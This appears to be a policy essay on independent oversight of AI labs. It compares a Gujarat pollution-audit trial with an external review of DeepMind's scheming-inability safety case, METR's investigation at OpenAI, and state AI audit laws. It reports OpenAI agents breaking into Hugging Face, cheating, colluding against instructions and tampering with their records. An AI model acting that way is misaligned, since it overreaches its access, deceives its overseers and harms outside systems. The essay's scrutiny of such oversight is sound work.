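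In 2022 Anthropic delayed the release of the first version of Claude, partly for further safety testing and partly to avoid speeding up competition. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. The company's leaders appear to have made both decisions, and it isn't known whether a reviewer had to persuade them.

A count of blocked releases would be hard to interpret on its own, for the same reason as an override rate. A more useful record would show, for each major release, what the reviewers first recommended, what management decided and what changed between the two. The companies could withhold technical details that might help attackers and publish the rest a year later.

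Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. A similar rule for releases would let an employee ask OpenAI to publish an objection that management had overruled. Under the present rule, though, OpenAI's own leaders settle the disagreement.

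## Outside reviewers: an audit trial in Gujarat and the audits of AI labs

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their safety work, but the companies largely choose these reviewers and decide what they may see, so the reviewers still depend on the companies. The best evidence of how much this dependence matters comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, in western India. Economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at half of the factories, then had the pollution measured independently.

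### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

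The state's High Court tried to limit the conflict of interest when it designed the system. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But it could also close a plant whose report showed a violation, so plants had a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

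*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors paid so little were probably inventing some of their readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

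To measure the plants' actual pollution, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements without warning. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. According to the colleges' measurements, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit.

### What the trial changed

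The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the audit system for those plants in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
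- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The colleges did not audit plants of this class, so they were not competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the legal limit. At the plants in the reformed system, they falsely reported about 5 in 100. Even at these plants, suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit.

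Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations.

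Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check, which is strong evidence that the cause was structural rather than a general change in the firms' honesty.

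### Four changes in one package

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes together. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would do little alone. If a plant pays more but nobody checks the audits, the auditor can keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. If somebody checks the audits but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but lets the fee fall below the cost of the work, the auditors cannot afford to take the measurements.

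Paying auditors for accuracy may have had an effect of its own. When that pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling through the previous year. But the researchers did not randomise this change separately, so something else could have caused the jump. So a regulator who copied only the bonus could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

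The trial is also more informative about dishonesty than about sincere error. An auditor who reports a measurement that nobody took knows the report is false. Moore and colleagues' theory of moral seduction concerns auditors who come to believe their own biased reports, and paying auditors for accuracy may help less in those cases. Random assignment might still help, because it interrupts the long relationships in which this bias grows.

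The trial gives reason to ask who selects an AI company's reviewer, who pays the reviewer and who checks the reviewer's work. Gujarat's auditors could visit the plant, and they sent their reports straight to the regulator. Reviewers of AI companies can't count on either, so it also matters what they are allowed to see and who decides what they can publish.

### A review of DeepMind's safety case

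Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

DeepMind did not commission the review, and the paper mentions no fee from Google, so the six reviewers had a great deal of freedom. However, they saw little beyond what the company had published. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

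Because they lacked access, the reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to make its deployment decision or had written it as a research exercise. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They did not know who would supervise the model, or how.

That last gap mattered because DeepMind's argument relied on human supervision. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a misaligned AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. It then presented tests in which the model fell short of that. Barrett and colleagues objected that the first step was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind had said that threat modelling and examples supported this step, but they found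 only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees.

The reviewers also offered counterexamples, including the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 it installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, without anyone needing to hide anything from a supervisor. The reviewers added that people who oversee AI face time pressure, too many alerts and automation bias, and that companies have a commercial reason to weaken oversight.

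DeepMind's researchers had already listed some of these problems, including the commercial one, but concluded that their case would hold in the near future. The outsiders thought the same problems left that conclusion unproven. The two groups disagreed less about the facts than about which flaws were serious, a judgment that a shared rationale would influence. The insiders may have been right that the model posed little danger, and Barrett and colleagues did not try to show that it would cause harm.

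The critics had biases too. They set out to break the argument to counter its authors' confirmation bias, and their paper also argues for external review. Some had never worked on a safety case before. The critics praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Readers can compare the two papers, which offers some check on the critics.

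The review came too late to influence the model's release. DeepMind intended its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but the critique appeared almost a year after the original paper. So that reviews can inform real decisions, Barrett and colleagues want developers to let trusted outsiders run their own tests and inspect logs, or at least to provide evidence that the company applied the controls it describes. They also recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues and to be criticised by them.

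### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR, which tests AI models, had much better access at OpenAI but less freedom. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

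OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. The first visit was planned to last two days. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

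OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated the attack or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore had no mandate to judge the people who had advised on 27 June that the test did not have to stop.

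OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. This helps readers judge whether the gaps matter, though they have to take METR's word for it. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR corrected errors and also revised the report's emphasis and tone.

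METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It couldn't use the credits to pay salaries, and without AI three people could not have analysed so much material in the time they had. But OpenAI also supplied the evidence, and most of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading.

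METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

METR was in a similar position to an auditor who wants to keep a client, except that it stood to lose access instead of a fee. Someone other than the client can pay an auditor's fee, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Access is harder to replace because it depends on the company's consent, unless a law requires the company to grant it.

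Readers debated these terms in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One said the report was not independent "in any sense", because OpenAI controlled the redactions and METR's future access. This reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and a third thought the report was much better than having only the company's own account.

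All three have a point. The report describes OpenAI's agents cheating, cooperating against instructions and tampering with their records, so it is hardly a whitewash. But its limits shielded OpenAI's managers from scrutiny more than its models. METR itself had proposed a broader approach in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, the investigations of the most serious ones.

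### What three states require

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither law requires developers to be audited. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. Because the laws don't require audits, they don't have to define what makes an auditor independent.

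Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, gives the fullest account of the auditor's position. The developer hires the auditor and may pay for the work, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The audit report must name everyone who took part and disclose any conflicts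 of interest.

These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor who owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year. An auditor who expects five more years of fees has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. The bill's ban on a "financial interest" might cover that expectation, but that would be an odd reading, since every paid auditor hopes for more work.

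In some respects, Gujarat's old system was stricter than the audit section of the Illinois bill. It made a plant change auditors after three years and limited how many plants a team could take on. The Illinois section does neither, and it doesn't provide for re-checks.

| Review | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer can see | Who controls publication | Who checks the reviewer |
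|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on visits | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant, on visits | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers themselves | No fee from Google mentioned | Mainly published documents | The reviewers | Readers, who can compare both papers |
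| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | No fee, but free credits from OpenAI | Internal records and staff | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | No outside body with the same data |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer, with redactions | No re-check in the bill's audit section |

Illinois's rules are strongest on access. Auditors will be entitled to whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes. Unlike METR, they won't depend on goodwill, although a developer may make them read material on its premises and restrict their notes.

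The auditor checks whether a developer has met the act's requirements, mainly that it write and follow a safety framework. A company could pass by carefully following weak rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their frameworks. The assessment of internal controls is more promising, because the Illinois General Assembly text requires auditors to examine how the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. An auditor could use this to ask how often management overruled its safety reviewers, a figure that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes.

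Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper (2026) cites as a sign that independent audits are being considered outside Illinois.

### Protection for employees who report problems

An annual audit will miss a lot that employees see every day, so whistleblower laws matter too. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation, ask the court for an order against the company and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Recovering fees is important because few employees could otherwise afford to sue a company the size of OpenAI.

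Illinois adds an internal reporting procedure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must let employees report anonymously, update them each month on what has happened to their report, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. Employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

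The monthly updates should make it harder for a manager to quietly drop a complaint. The quarterly summaries could be useful to part-time directors, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But like Meta's, they will often arrive too late for anyone to stop a launch.

The Senate's text of the Illinois bill defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition fits an embedded reviewer at an AI company well, but it might leave out an engineer in another department who happens to notice such a risk.

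None of these rights helps with errors that a reviewer has come to see as normal. An outside auditor is more likely to question those errors, but may not know where to look unless an employee tells them.

### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

The reviews described here were fairly cheap for the companies involved, which weakens any objection from developers that audits cost too much. METR's credits cost the equivalent of 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue above which Illinois requires an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive.

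Delay may be the bigger drawback. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work. A team of six working full time could have done it in about three weeks, which is still a long time to hold back a finished model. The Illinois audit is annual and no release has to wait for it, but that also means it can't stop a dangerous launch.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A full report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals, and a competitor would learn a lot from a description of how a company trains its models. Illinois therefore lets developers redact what they publish. Barrett and colleagues accept that some evidence must stay confidential, but want the developer to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

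The Illinois rules protect secrets partly by limiting what the state sees. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep a copy while it deploys a model and for five years afterward. An official who suspected a lenient audit would have to judge it from the developer's redacted version. Letting a few cleared officials read the full report on the developer's premises would sacrifice little secrecy, since the auditors already work that way.

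There may also be too few qualified auditors. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet. CCIA has an interest in the matter, but METR's report supports its concern: three people had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI. The 2028 start date gives firms some time to hire and train. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of doing the job properly, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use.

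Auditors depend more on each client when the market is small. An auditor whose only clients are two AI developers could lose half its income by upsetting one. A large auditor with many clients has more reason to protect its reputation, but Duflo and colleagues note that even high concentration in US audit markets has not reliably ensured honest reporting.

### Could a state assign the auditors?

Illinois could use Gujarat's approach to keep auditors from depending on developers for repeat business. Developers would pay into a fund, and the state would pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts. Self-funded American health plans follow a milder version of this rule, which makes them rotate their external reviewers.

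Random assignment would work differently for AI companies than for textile factories, because an auditor needs months to understand how a large developer trains and tests its models. Assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when clients are complicated, as in financial auditing. A term of three years, say, would give an auditor time to learn the business, and keeping the contract would not depend on pleasing the developer.

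Re-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. The engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's smoke measurements with the same instruments and compare the results. A second AI auditor could re-check factual matters, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported, whether its logs match the published scores and whether a safeguard was switched on. A state could pay auditors for accuracy on these points.

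Whether ordinary human oversight is strong enough to contain a model is a matter of judgment rather than a measurement of this kind, so two honest and competent teams could disagree about it, as DeepMind's researchers and their critics did. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team, they might learn to guess what that team would write. For such questions, it would be safer for both teams to reach their conclusions separately and publish any disagreement.
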